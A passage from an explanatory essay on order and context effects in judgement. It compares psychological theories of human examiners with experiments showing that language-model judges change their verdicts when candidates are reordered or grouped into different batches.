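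where $S_i$ is the item's quality and $k_i$ is its rank, counting from the worst. The judgement is a weighted average of the two,

$$J_i = w R_i + (1 - w) F_i$$

with $w$ between 0 and 1. $J_i$ also lies between 0 and 1, so on a scale from 1 to 6 the rating is $1 + 5J_i$.

For example, a judge might rate a trainee of quality 6 with trainees of quality 2, 7, 8 and 10 also in mind. The trainee being rated is halfway between 2 and 10, so $R$ is 0.5, but ranks second from the bottom of five, so $F$ is 0.25. With equal weights, $J$ is 0.375 and the rating is 2.9. If a 3 and a 4 replace the 7 and the 8, the range stays the same but the trainee ranks fourth from the bottom, so $F$ rises to 0.75 and the rating to 4.1. If instead a 5 replaces the 2 in the original five, the rank stays the same but the range narrows, so $R$ falls to 0.2 and the rating to 2.1.

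The theory fits the medical experiments rather well. When doctors estimated what share of trainees would do better, they were estimating something close to $1 - F$, and their estimates moved as the theory predicts. The theory could also explain why the poor video's score barely changed, because the worst item a judge has in mind has $R = 0$ and $F = 0$ whatever the others are like. The good video averaged only 4.36 out of 6 when it came first, so the clinicians could presumably imagine better trainees, which left room for its score to change. But the theory is about how judges place a performance on a scale, and it doesn't explain why the clinicians wrote about different parts of the performance.

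It also has no term for order. To explain why the immediately preceding candidate matters most, we have to add an assumption about which items the judge has in mind, such as the associative recall that Radbruch and Schiprowski proposed for the grant interviews.

### The calibration account

*Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* (Unkelbach and Memmert, 2014) starts from a different problem, which is that an examiner who hears the first of many oral exams doesn't yet know what the others will be like. If the first student gets an A and the second is much better, the examiner has no higher grade to give. If the first student fails, everyone who performs similarly should fail too. A middle grade leaves room to grade later students higher or lower. Judges who want to be consistent therefore avoid extreme grades until they have worked out how performances should map onto the scale,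 a process the paper calls calibration. As a result, good students get lower grades when they go first, and bad students get higher ones.

In one experiment, 85 students and 16 professors judged videos of real oral exams, with the same performance placed first or fifth in a series of six. Good performances received an A 11.5% of the time when shown fifth and never when shown first. Poor performances received an F 30.6% of the time when shown fifth and 22.4% of the time when shown first.

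In another experiment, German football referees judged ten fouls, each chosen so that a yellow card (a formal warning) was about as likely as not. Referees who saw the scenes as a series, in match order, gave a card 36.4% of the time, compared with 47.3% for those who judged each scene on its own, in random order.

Memory could explain much of this. In the decision-by-sampling model of Stewart, Chater and Brown, a referee compares a foul with a sample of other fouls. At the start of a match, the sample has to come from the referee's whole career, which includes some terrible fouls, so a bad one looks less severe. Later the sample comes from the match itself, and the same foul ranks as more severe. This produces the same pattern as calibration, even if the referee has no wish to keep grades in reserve.

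In one experiment that separates the two explanations, gymnastics judges rated a single routine as bad, average or good. Half expected to rate eight routines and half expected to rate only one. The judges who expected one chose "bad" or "good" 57.2% of the time, compared with 25% for those who expected eight. Nobody had seen an earlier routine, so only the expectation of more routines could have caused the difference. Unkelbach and Memmert call this evidence suggestive and present calibration as an addition to theories such as Parducci's.

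### The similarity account

Range-frequency theory can't account for assimilation. Under the theory, adding a better item to the set can lower the ratings of the others or leave them unchanged, but never raise them. Thomas Mussweiler's selective accessibility model allows both assimilation and contrast. The judge first gets a rough impression of whether two candidates are alike, and then looks for evidence to confirm it. As Mussweiler explains in *'Everything is relative'*, a search for similarities leads to assimilation and a search for differences leads to contrast. A judge who thinks two gymnasts are alike will look for the first one's strengths in the second, find some of them, and give the second a higher score.

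In *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006) asked participants to score gymnasts' routines and varied the gymnasts' apparent nationality. A good first routine raised the second gymnast's score when participants believed that the two came from the same country and lowered it when they believed that the countries differed, as Kramer, Jones and Sharma (2013) recount in *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness*. Nationality has no bearing on how well someone performed a routine, so both effects look like bias.

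Haar (2004), in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, changed the judge's frame of mind instead. Participants first did an apparently unrelated task that directed their attention to similarities or to differences. They then played a teacher grading two students, the first of whom did well or badly. Focusing on similarities made assimilation more likely, while focusing on differences made contrast more likely. Assimilation was the stronger effect across three experiments. In later experiments, participants chose the exam questions and asked harder ones when they expected a strong student. An examiner who chooses the questions can therefore help create the evidence that confirms an expectation.

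When successive items are less similar, assimilation can weaken without turning into contrast. Kramer and colleagues had 34 white students rate the attractiveness of 200 faces. The average correlation between successive ratings was 0.22 when the two faces were of the same sex and 0.11 when they were not.

A more serious difficulty is that anyone can find similarities and differences in almost any pair. Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, predicted assimilation because the divers were of the same sex, wore similar clothing and did many of the same dives. After finding contrast, Kramer suggested in The Conversation that judges of synchronised diving learn to look for tiny differences between partners and carry the habit over to the next pair. That may be true, but the theory would have explained the opposite result equally well. The nationality experiment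 is more convincing because the researchers decided in advance which pairs should seem alike.

### Where the predictions clash

Range-frequency theory alone does not predict a score for the first candidate. With a single item, both of its fractions are zero divided by zero, so the judge has to draw on remembered candidates. If those cover a wide range, a good first candidate will get a moderate score, as calibration also predicts. The similarity account also needs an earlier candidate for comparison. None of the three explains why examiners at Keele gave the same videos lower scores later on. Calibration should raise the scores of good performances over time and lower those of poor ones, whereas a general decline looks more like fatigue or growing strictness.

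The first slot also creates a problem for two of the medical experiments. In the 2015 study, the baseline for each video was its score in first place. Calibration would therefore raise the good video's score in second place, whatever came before it. The 2013 study has the same problem, because the good trainees came first in one group and last in the other. The borderline results are less vulnerable, since a judge who avoids extremes would barely change the score of a middling performance. The *JAMA* experiment is the least vulnerable, because every physician had scored three videos before the borderline ones.

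Range-frequency theory predicts that a strong candidate will lower the next candidate's score. The similarity account predicts this only if the two candidates seem different, and calibration gives the immediate predecessor no special role. Calibration alone therefore cannot explain the *JAMA* result. If the assimilation among essay raters is real and not a drift in leniency, range-frequency theory alone cannot explain it.

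The accounts differ most when a neighbour is nearly identical. If a candidate ranks third of five, $F$ is 0.5. Adding a slightly better candidate lowers $F$ to 0.4, and adding a slightly worse one raises it to 0.6. The size of the gap makes no difference as long as the newcomer stays within the existing range. The similarity account predicts that such a close neighbour should pull the score towards its own. Calibration suggests that the two should get the same grade, because a consistent judge can't easily justify different ones. If the judge graded the first too harshly, the second may then be graded too harshly as well.

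The field records also conflict on the effect of similarity. Among both grant interviewers and asylum judges, a favourable decision hurt the next candidate more when the two candidates were alike, whereas a gymnast who followed a good routine did better if the previous gymnast shared their nationality. The asylum result may not count against the similarity account, since those judges may not have been comparing applicants. The interview result is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because the next candidate's outcome depended on the previous candidate's quality as well as on the vote.

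One possible reconciliation is that a shared background may make a judge more likely to compare two candidates, while the gap in their performance determines whether the comparison pushes their scores apart. Testing this would require an experiment that varies background and performance separately. The nationality experiment already suggests that this explanation is incomplete, because changing the background alone reversed the effect.

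## Tests that reorder the candidates an AI judge sees

A language model keeps nothing from one prompt to the next, so a researcher can give the same AI judge the same candidates in any number of orders. If the verdict changes more often across orders than it does when the researcher repeats the same prompt, the order is responsible. Human examiners can't mark a set of essays a second time as if they hadn't seen them, so experiments on people have to compare groups of judges who saw different orders.

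The simplest test gives a judge the same two answers in two prompts, with their order swapped in the second. According to Frohmann and colleagues, Peiyi Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that this swap can reverse a model's verdict, even though nothing else in the prompt changes. Researchers have since found the same effect in much newer models, but its size varies greatly between judges.

### Teachers and a model compare children's stories

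No More Marking runs writing assessments for schools by comparative judgement, in which a teacher sees two pieces of writing side by side and picks the better one. The organisation asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) to judge 398 pairs drawn from 48 stories by ten-year-olds. Teachers had already judged every pair. The model had to list the technical features of both stories, with quotations, before it decided. It ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from its output. When the organisation swapped the order of the stories, 23% of the decisions changed, and the model tended to favour the second story.

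For comparison, No More Marking counted 37,264,475 human decisions in its database, of which 19,003,267 (51%) went to the script on the left. That imbalance looks trivial compared with 23%, though with so many decisions it can't be chance.

The two figures measure different things, though. The 23% is a flip rate, while the 51% is the share of decisions that went to one slot, and the database doesn't show what the teachers would have decided with the scripts swapped. To put both on one scale, suppose a judge picks the left script in either order for a share $L$ of the pairs, and the right script in either order for a share $R$. The flip rate is $L + R$. In all other pairs the judge's favourite wins, and if the scripts take sides at random, it is on the left half the time. The share of decisions that go to the left is then

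$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{L - R}{2}$$

For this to equal 51%, $L$ must exceed $R$ by 2 percentage points. The teachers' flip rate could be as low as 2%, or much higher if their left and right preferences mostly cancel. The model's flip rate of 23% means that at most 61.5% of its decisions went to the second story, and this is the figure to compare with the teachers' 51%. People probably have the weaker slot preference, but we can't tell from these data how often a swap would change their minds.

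### Trained judges in two fixed orders

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested five judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters trained specifically to compare answers. They ran each judge three times on six benchmarks of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, once with the pairs in their original order, once with every pair flipped, and once with a random mixture of the two.

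The worst result came from RRM-7B, a judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. On the instruction-following benchmark PPE-IFEval, it picked the better answer 29.6% of the time in one fixed order and 75.8% in the other, a difference of 46.2 points. With the two orders mixed at random, it scored 51.0%, close to chance. On IFBench, another instruction-following benchmark, its accuracy was 30.2% in one order and 74.2% in the other.

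RRM-7B's accuracy on PPE-IFEval differed by 46.2 percentage points between the two answer orders, so at least 46.2% of its verdicts must have changed with the order. A preference for one slot can produce such a large difference only if the better answer is in the same slot in most of the dataset. If the better answers had been split evenly between the slots, the same judge would have scored close to 50% in both orders, and comparing the two scores would not have revealed its preference.

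A small swing is therefore weak evidence of stability. The Qwen 2.5 version of RM-R1-7B, another reasoning judge, scored 54.8% and 50.4% in the two fixed orders of PPE-IFEval. A judge could get those scores whether it changed 5% of its verdicts between the orders or more than 90%, because changes from right to wrong cancel changes from wrong to right.

With that caveat, the judges differed widely. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the gap between a judge's best and worst run was 22.1 points for RRM-7B and 4.6 and 6.2 points for two versions of RM-R1-7B. It was 2.5 points for Rubric-RM, which first writes a list of criteria, and 1.3 points for Rubric-ARM, Xu and colleagues' own judge, which they trained on shuffled pairs. All five are similar in size, so a small judge doesn't necessarily have a large slot preference.

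### Why close pairs flip most

Suppose a judge likes answer A better than answer B by an amount $d$, based on their content, and gives whichever answer comes first a bonus $b$. With A first, A wins if

$$d + b > 0$$

and with A second, A wins if

$$d - b > 0$$

The two verdicts agree when $d$ is larger than $b$ in absolute size and differ when it is smaller, so a slot preference of constant size affects the outcome only in close contests. With a bonus of 0.5, an answer ahead by 2 wins from either slot, while an answer ahead by 0.3 wins only when it comes first.

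RRM-7B's results fit this account. Its accuracy swung by far the most on the two benchmarks where it could barely tell good answers from bad, scoring 51% and 53% in the random mixture. On the other four, where it scored between 66% and 78%, the swings were 8 to 12 points. But difficulty alone isn't enough to produce a large swing. PPE-IFEval was nearly as hard for RM-R1-7B, yet that model's accuracy hardly moved, perhaps because it had no consistent preference for one slot.

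Repeated judgements give more direct support. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) had three models, which they don't name, judge each pair 12 times in each order on five datasets. The models' output was slightly random, so a verdict could change even when the order stayed the same. Even so, for all but 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset, at least one of the two orders produced the same verdict all 12 times.

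Vardasbi and colleagues suggest that the verdict is stable in the order where the judge's slot preference and its opinion of the answers favor the same candidate. In the formula, $d$ and $b$ then add up, and a little randomness can't change the verdict. In the other order they offset each other, and if they are nearly equal, the verdict may vary between runs. Swapping the candidates only once can therefore miss a pair whose verdict would have flipped on the next attempt.

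They also found that, within one dataset, the same model favoured the earlier answer in some pairs and the later answer in others, by varying amounts. So a developer can't correct the scores just by subtracting the judge's average slot preference from each one.

### Measuring instability when several answers share a prompt

Most of what we know about joint scoring comes from Frohmann and colleagues, who published their results in August 2026. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and gave it three tasks: grading passages for a search engine (up to 20 per prompt), finding the passages that support an answer to a question (up to 10), and grading candidate answers to the same request (up to 4).

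The answer form described in the opening section yields a probability for each of the four possible grades, from 0 to 3. The researchers turn these into one score by computing the expected grade and dividing by the top grade:

$$s = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{g=0}^{3} g\,P(g)$$

If the probabilities of grades 0 to 3 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the expected grade is 1.9 and the score is 1.9 / 3 = 0.63. The calculation uses no random sampling and produces almost no ties. In the search task, 99.6% of the scores for a query were distinct.

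Even so, the scores are not perfectly reproducible, because the software may bundle prompts differently from one run to the next. To measure this effect, Frohmann and colleagues kept the order fixed, varied only the bundling, and checked which passages scored above a cutoff. Two such sets of passages overlapped by 98%, counting the passages in both sets as a share of those in either. When they shuffled the passages, the overlap for the same model was 84%, so most of the change in those selections came from the shuffle.

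The form also affects the result. In the search task, rankings became less accurate and less stable when the placeholder grade in every position was 3 instead of 0, so order effects measured this way partly reflect the form.

To measure instability, the researchers show the judge the same candidates in ten random orders and rank the candidates by score each time. They compare each pair of rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If $\bar{\tau}$ is the average of these correlations, their index, called τ-PSI, is

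$$\frac{1 - \bar{\tau}}{2}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of candidate pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the index is the average share of pairs whose order changes. For example, the rankings A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D disagree on one pair out of six, so $\tau$ is 0.67 and the index is 0.17. A judge that ignored the order in which candidates were presented would score 0, and one that ranked at random would score about 0.5.

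When untrained Qwen3-4B graded candidate answers, its index was 0.345, meaning that about a third of all pairs of answers changed places from one random order to another. The index was 0.298 for search and 0.224 for the question task. The search prompt had told the model to evaluate every document independently. Qwen3-4B isn't unusual, since the average for search across eleven models with up to 32 billion parameters was 0.287.

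To separate the effect of order from everything else in a score, Frohmann and colleagues write it as a sum:

$$f_B(x, \pi) = \mu_B(x) + \delta_B(x, \pi)$$

Here $x$ is the request together with its set of candidates, $B$ is the number of candidates per prompt, and $\pi$ is their order. The order-free part, $\mu_B$, is a candidate's average score over all possible orders. The order residual, $\delta_B$, is its score in one particular order minus that average. If an answer averages 0.60 and gets 0.68 in one order, its residual there is +0.08. A candidate's residuals average zero over all orders by definition.

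A judge with no residual could still be wrong, because the order-free part contains both the judge's errors about the answer itself and any influence from the other candidates. A different set of candidates would give a different $\mu_B$.

### Which answers become training data

Developers often use such scores to pick training data. They take the highest-scoring answer to a request as the "chosen" example and the lowest-scoring as the "rejected" one, then train another model to prefer the first. Frohmann and colleagues counted how often this pair changed between two random orders of the same answers. For untrained Qwen3-4B, it changed 87.7% of the time, averaged over five collections.

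The measure is strict because the pair counts as changed if either the best or the worst answer is different, so a high rate of change doesn't necessarily mean the model is choosing at random. With $n$ answers there are $n(n-1)$ possible pairs, so two random picks would differ with probability $1 - 1/(n(n-1))$, which is over 90% even with four answers. The last column of the table gives this probability for each collection.

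| Collection | Answers per request | Pair changed, untrained Qwen3-4B | Pair changed, random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench-2 | 4 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| RM-Bench | 6 | 86.9% | 96.7% |
| Nectar | 7 | 90.5% | 97.6% |
| PPE-MATH | 8 | 92.0% | 98.2% |
| PPE MMLU-Pro | 8 | 93.0% | 98.2% |

The model does slightly better than chance in every collection. RewardBench-2 is the cleanest test of order because its four answers fit in one prompt. In the other collections, the answers fill two prompts, so a shuffle can also change which answers are judged together, which may cause some of the instability.

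Many of these changes affect whether the developer gets the right answer. In the four collections that mark answers only as right or wrong, the model's top answer was right in some of the ten orders and wrong in others for 65.4% of requests.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did better, with 48.9% of pairs changing, but that number depends on how ties are broken. The model gives whole grades, and nearly half of its candidate pairs get the same one. The 48.9% figure applies when the program breaks ties by a rule unrelated to the prompt, such as an identification number, so that the same answer wins every time. Many sorting programs instead leave tied items in the order they arrived, so a shuffle changes which answer wins, and the figure rises to 85.1%. For a developer who wants stable training pairs from GPT-5.4, the sorting rule therefore matters as much as the model.

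When Frohmann and colleagues repeated identical prompts to GPT-5.4 for three search queries, 96.3% of the grades agreed. Its flip rate therefore includes some noise unrelated to order.

### Why equal ranking quality hides the problem

Developers usually choose a judge by how well it ranks. In search, the standard measure is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant items are near the top of the first ten places. Frohmann and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen3-4B by different methods, and all five scored almost the same, between 0.449 and 0.459. They then fixed a cutoff for each version and compared the sets of passages that passed it when the passages were presented in different orders. The average overlap between two such sets ranged from 66% for the least stable version to 84% for the most stable.

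The measure misses this partly because it doesn't use the scores. A candidate's score can fall below a cutoff while the ranking stays the same, as with the essays in the opening section.

Averaging over many requests hides even more of the effect of order. If a judge gets request 1 right and request 2 wrong in one order, and the reverse in another, its accuracy is 50% both times even though both decisions changed. Similarly, the most stable trained version's quality score on RewardBench-2 varied by only 0.02 across ten orders, but its chosen and rejected pair changed in 36% of comparisons between two orders.

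Higher quality doesn't ensure stability either. Ordinary fine-tuning on about 30,000 requests raised Qwen3-4B's score for picking the best answer from 0.655 to 0.684, but the share of pairs that changed fell only from 87.7% to 86.9%. In search, Frohmann and colleagues compared seven systems of similar average quality on 18 collections. On 11 of the collections, the system with the best rankings did not have the most stable selections.

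### Is joint scoring still worth it?

Scoring each answer alone would remove order effects entirely, but scoring answers together sometimes leads to a better top answer. Frohmann and colleagues gave one model the same answers one at a time and four at a time. Joint scoring raised the quality of the top answer from 0.711 to 0.807 on PPE-MATH, from 0.602 to 0.675 on PPE MMLU-Pro, and by 0.020 on RewardBench-2. The gain on Nectar was almost zero, and on RM-Bench quality fell from 0.755 to 0.715.

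The gains plausibly arise because both PPE collections consist of questions with a correct answer. If three solutions to a mathematics problem reach the same result and a fourth does not, the judge has a clue that the fourth may be wrong, which it would lack if it read the fourth alone. RM-Bench consists of adversarial comparisons designed to mislead judges, and the other answers may distract the judge more than they help it there. The experiment doesn't test these explanations.

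Order effects don't explain the loss on RM-Bench. Even when the researchers averaged the joint scores over ten orders, quality was 0.033 lower than with single scoring. Gemma-E4B, a model from another family, showed the same gain on PPE-MATH and the same loss on RM-Bench, so the pattern isn't specific to Qwen.

Frohmann and colleagues had trained the model in the main comparison to resist order effects, so an untrained judge may gain less. In search, joint scoring did not change the trained model's average quality but lowered the untrained model's by 0.062.

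### A weak slot preference can coexist with unstable rankings

Researchers often test for order effects by checking whether answers in some positions win more often than others. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) did this for GPT-5.2 in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. GPT-5.2 ranked answers from five versions of a Llama model to 3,000 questions, five times per question, with the answers in a new random order each time. The correlation between an answer's position and its final rank was only 0.047. Depending on their position, answers were ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with 20% for a judge with no position preference. This spread is small, but it is unlikely to be chance with 15,000 rankings.

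The rankings themselves were less steady than this suggests. Two rankings of the same five answers had an average Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.776, so about 11% of the pairs of answers changed places. Sana and colleagues did not repeat the same order, so some of these changes may come from randomness in GPT-5.2's output. The 11% is still much lower than the 34.5% for untrained Qwen3-4B, but GPT-5.2 judged different answers, which may have been easier to tell apart.

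In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) found a more extreme case. They had three small models rank films or books for users, with each list shown in 20 random orders. For lists of 25, between 15% and 21% of the pairs changed places in the ranking from one order to another. One of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, put items from later slots into its top five more often than items from early ones. Bito and colleagues then applied a correction that estimates and adjusts for such a preference. The slots became more equal, but 44% of the pairs of films now changed places. Equal slots therefore don't show that a ranking is consistent, since random rankings would have no slot preference either.

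The direction of the preference also differs. Llama-3.2-3B favoured late slots in film lists, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the second of two stories. Qwen3-4B gave higher scores to passages in early slots, and GPT-5.2 also favoured early slots very slightly. The tasks and prompts differed too, so we can't attribute all of the variation to the models. Part of Qwen3-4B's preference for early slots came from the answer form, and using a different placeholder weakened that preference.

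The average advantage of a slot also explains little of Qwen3-4B's instability. In the search task, Frohmann and colleagues divided each query's 100 passages among five prompts and measured how much each passage's score varied between shuffles. The passage's slot and the prompt it was in (first, second and so on) together explained less than a fifth of that variation. The rest may come largely from which other passages shared the prompt, but it could also include slot preferences that differ from query to query, like those Vardasbi and colleagues found between pairs. Shuffling alone can't separate these two effects when it changes both a passage's slot and its neighbours.

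## Tests that change which items an AI judge sees together

Separating the effect of a candidate's neighbours from the effect of its position in the batch requires changing one while keeping the other fixed, as Xie and Alanwar did in October 2026. Most of their items are unrelated. A review of a dentist, for example, contains no information about whether someone else's dinner deserved four stars, so a verdict that changes with the batch is hard to defend as a correction.

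### The same 2,000 items in different batches

Xie and Alanwar gave language models three scoring tasks. In the harm task, the model rates social media comments on a five-level scale, and the decision is whether a comment reaches the level for insults or harassment aimed at a person. In the grading task, it compares a student's short science answer with a reference answer, and the decision is whether the student was right. In the star task, it estimates how many stars a reviewer gave, and the decision is whether the reviewer gave at least four.

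The researchers sampled 2,000 items for each task. Every model graded each item alone, then graded the full set three more times, each time with the items randomly divided into 80 prompts of 25. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling of words did not affect the grades.

Verdicts can also change for trivial reasons. To measure this, Xie and Alanwar kept one partition fixed and renamed the item labels, reworded the instruction, or ran the same prompts one at a time instead of in parallel. Running them one at a time changed only 0.5–2.1% of decisions on harm and grading, so computer arithmetic has little effect. The table gives the share of decisions that changed in a new random partition, with the largest share for any baseline in brackets.

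| Model | Harm | Grading | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% (4.6%) | 12.9% (4.7%) | 3.9% (2.2%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% (6.2%) | 11.7% (4.6%) | 3.6% (1.7%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0% (4.4%) | 10.7% (4.2%) | 2.9% (1.4%) |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7% (5.9%) | 21.7% (8.4%) | 3.5% (2.1%) |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2% (6.5%) | 15.6% (8.0%) | 2.9% (1.3%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0% (3.8%) | 9.1% (2.8%) | not run |
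| Qwen3-32B | 14.6% (5.5%) | 10.3% (4.7%) | not run |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4% (2.6%) | 5.9% (1.8%) | not run |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1% (3.2%) | 10.6% (4.3%) | not run |

On harm and grading, new batches changed more than twice as many decisions as the largest baseline, except for GLM-4-9B on grading, where the ratio was just under two. On the star task, the models gave a different number of stars to 16–21% of the reviews, but most of those changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the cutoff. The effect on star decisions also fell short of a threshold that Xie and Alanwar had set before the experiment, so they claim a general effect only for judgements with real ambiguity.

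A judge's confidence is a poor guide to which items will get the same decision when the batches change. On harm and grading, 14–38% of the items that a model was unsure about when it graded them alone got different decisions between two ways of splitting the items into batches. So did 6–21% of the items it was sure about.

On the harm and grading tasks, larger models did somewhat better on average, changing 10.1% of their decisions compared with 14.8% for the five smaller models. This is weak evidence for a trend, because the Qwen models don't improve steadily with size on the harm task, and the Gemma and GLM families each have only one larger model. Smaller batches didn't help much. With five items in a prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from those the same model made on single items, compared with 12–23% with fifty items.

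### Why accuracy barely changes

A developer who checked these judges against human labels would see little wrong. Xie and Alanwar measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the judge gives a random positive item a higher level than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Grading items in batches instead of alone changed AUROC by −0.033 to +0.010 for the five smaller models. For Qwen3-4B on harm, AUROC was 0.781 alone and 0.777 in batches, although more than one in eight decisions differed between two partitions.

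As in the reordering tests, accuracy stays level because new errors replace old ones. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the error rates in two batches and $e_{AB}$ is the share of items that the judge gets wrong in both, the flip rate is

$$F = e_A + e_B - 2e_{AB}$$

We can't tell from error rates alone how many of a judge's decisions change when the same items are partitioned differently. A judge that is wrong about 25% of the items in each of two partitions might make the same mistakes both times, so that no decisions change, or entirely different mistakes, so that half of its decisions change.

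AUROC also doesn't depend on where the cutoff lies. Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it graded them one at a time and 31% when it graded them in batches, while its AUROC rose slightly. In an earlier sample, the same model flagged 58% of the comments that targeted a race when it read them one at a time and 35% in batches. GLM-4-9B's rate on those same comments rose in batches, from 49% to 55%. A platform that switched to batches to save money could therefore change how much abuse it removes without seeing the change in its accuracy figures.

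### From a small shift in score to a changed decision

As the opening section noted, flips grow roughly with the square root of the variance that context adds to the scores. Xie and Alanwar derive this from a model in which each decision depends on whether a hidden score passes a cutoff. Suppose that the scores follow a bell curve with the cutoff in the middle, and let $D$ be the share of the variance that comes from context. The correlation between an item's scores in two contexts is then $1 - D$, and the flip rate is

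$$F = \frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}$$

For $D = 0.01$, the square root of 0.02 is 0.141, and dividing by $\pi$ gives 0.045. For $D = 0.10$, the exact formula gives 0.451 divided by $\pi$, or 0.144. So ten times the variance produces only about three times as many flips, and a remedy that removed nine tenths of the variance due to context would still leave nearly a third of the flips.

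Fewer decisions change when the cutoff is far from the middle, because fewer items lie near it. If only the top 16% of items pass, an effect that accounts for 1% of the variance changes about 2.7% of decisions.

AUROC falls in proportion to $D$, not its square root. Suppose a judge has an AUROC of 0.80 when context has no influence. If context then contributes a tenth of the variance within each class, positive and negative, AUROC drops only to about 0.79, even though 14% of decisions would flip in a class whose median is at the cutoff.

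On harm and grading, Xie and Alanwar estimated $D$ at between 0.06 and 0.24. These estimates come from the flip rates, so the formula should reproduce those rates. Predicting patterns that they did not use to fit the model is a better test. Across six different batches, between 24.5% and 49.9% of the items did not always get the same decision, depending on the AI model and task. The bell-curve model predicted these shares with an average error of 0.4 percentage points. With more batches, it predicted too few items with mixed decisions, perhaps because context affects some items more than others.

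### Separating order, slot and membership

A new random partition changes an item's slot, the order of its neighbours and the membership of its batch at once. Xie and Alanwar therefore built three other kinds of batch, each of which keeps something fixed. The last column gives the results for Qwen3-8B's decisions on the harm task.

| What the researchers did | Order | Slot | Membership | Decisions changed |
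|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the item's slot and reordered the others | new | same | same | 9.3% |
| Reordered the whole batch | new | new | same | 12.8% |
| Kept the item's slot and replaced its neighbours | new | same | new | 13.0% |
| Drew a new random partition | new | new | new | 14.9% |

A new partition changes 14.9 points of results and reordering the whole batch changes 12.8, so the effect of membership is 2.1 points, or 14% of all the changes. Comparing a new partition with a test that keeps an item's slot but changes its neighbours gives the effect of the slot, which is 1.9 points, or about 12%. The other 10.9 points come from the order of the neighbours, plus a small part that arises because the effect of a slot can depend on the neighbouring items.

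The 9.3% in the first row slightly understates the effect of order, because only five slots per batch stayed fixed in this condition and one of them was the first, where decisions are unusually stable. Averaged over the five smaller models, reordering the other items changed 4.0% of decisions in the first slot and 9.9–11.8% in the other four. This makes sense, because the model writes the first verdict before any other verdict can influence it. When the first slot is weighted by its share of the full batch, order accounts for 69% of Qwen3-8B's changes on harm.

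Across the five smaller models, order accounted for 62–80% of the changed decisions on harm and grading, the slot for 5–17%, and membership for at most 14%. Membership looks more important when we measure variance in the hidden scores instead of changed decisions. In a more precise follow-up, in which each model graded every batch in nine orders, membership accounted for 11–22% of the variance that comes from context.

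The two measures differ mostly because the number of flips scales with the square root of the variance from context. If batch membership accounts for 25% of that variance, keeping membership fixed leaves 75%. The square root of 0.75 is 0.87, so flips fall by only 13%.

Xie and Alanwar originally planned a different measure of membership, which put its share at 22–44%. They later found that this measure gave the stable first slot too much weight, and with the right weights the share dropped to 10–30%. Membership still has a real effect on these judges.

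The small membership share means only that a set of neighbours has a small effect when averaged over all the ways to arrange it. The neighbours may still matter a lot through their order. When an item stays in the thirteenth slot and the others change places, a different twelve items come before it, with different verdicts. This analysis would therefore count the influence of an immediate predecessor, the strongest effect in the German grant interviews, as order and not as membership. The average effect matters in practice because reshuffling a batch can't remove it.

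### Swapping the texts and the earlier verdicts

To find out how the influence reaches a verdict, Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it wrote its verdict on a chosen item, edited what came before, and recorded the new probabilities. They tested 200 items per task, placing each both in the middle of a batch and at the end.

Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those the model had given to a different set of neighbours changed 7–23% of decisions. Keeping the verdicts and replacing only the neighbours' texts changed 9–26%. Both the earlier verdicts and the neighbours' texts therefore affect decisions, and neither has a clearly stronger effect.

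Replacing both the texts and the verdicts changed 9–22% of decisions. In seven of the ten combinations of model and task, this was less than either change alone, probably because a single swap leaves the model with verdicts that don't match the texts. In some cases, the mismatched versions gave a probability closer to 50% than either of the two consistent versions did. Some of the change after a single swap may therefore come from the mismatch rather than the ordinary influence of a neighbour.

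Other edits show that the content of the earlier verdicts matters. Lowering each earlier verdict by one level, where possible, changed 8–54% of decisions. Replacing them with the verdicts the model gave when it judged the same neighbours one at a time changed only 2–12%. Xie and Alanwar counted how many decisions changed but not in which direction, so these edits don't show whether a run of harsh verdicts makes the next one harsher.

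The other texts in a batch can probably affect a judge's decisions even when it doesn't write its verdicts as a list. In an earlier study of Chinese video comments, Xie and Alanwar used a commercial moderation model that returns a probability for each comment instead of writing all its verdicts in one answer. Moving from one comment per request to 16 changed 9.2% of decisions on one test set and 10.7% on another. Repeating the same batches changed less than 2% of decisions.

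### Grading an item alone is not the truth

Xie and Alanwar warn against treating the verdict on an item judged alone as correct and every different verdict as an error. They compared single-item decisions with the majority decision from thirteen random batches, after adjusting the cutoffs so that both gave the same number of positive decisions. The single-item decision differed from the majority for 10.4% of items, about as often as a decision from one more random batch differed from such a majority (11.0%).

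Single-item decisions don't consistently match human labels better than batched ones either. When the single-item decision differed from the majority decision across fifteen batches, the majority matched the human label more than half the time in four of the ten combinations of model and task, and 83% of the time in one of those four. Rewording the instruction also changed 3–8% of single-item decisions on the harm and grading tasks.

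Xie and Alanwar still recommend grading ambiguous items one at a time. The argument for this is that a student's mark shouldn't depend on which classmates' answers were in the same prompt, and it applies even if grading answers separately is no more accurate.

### Screening studies for a literature review

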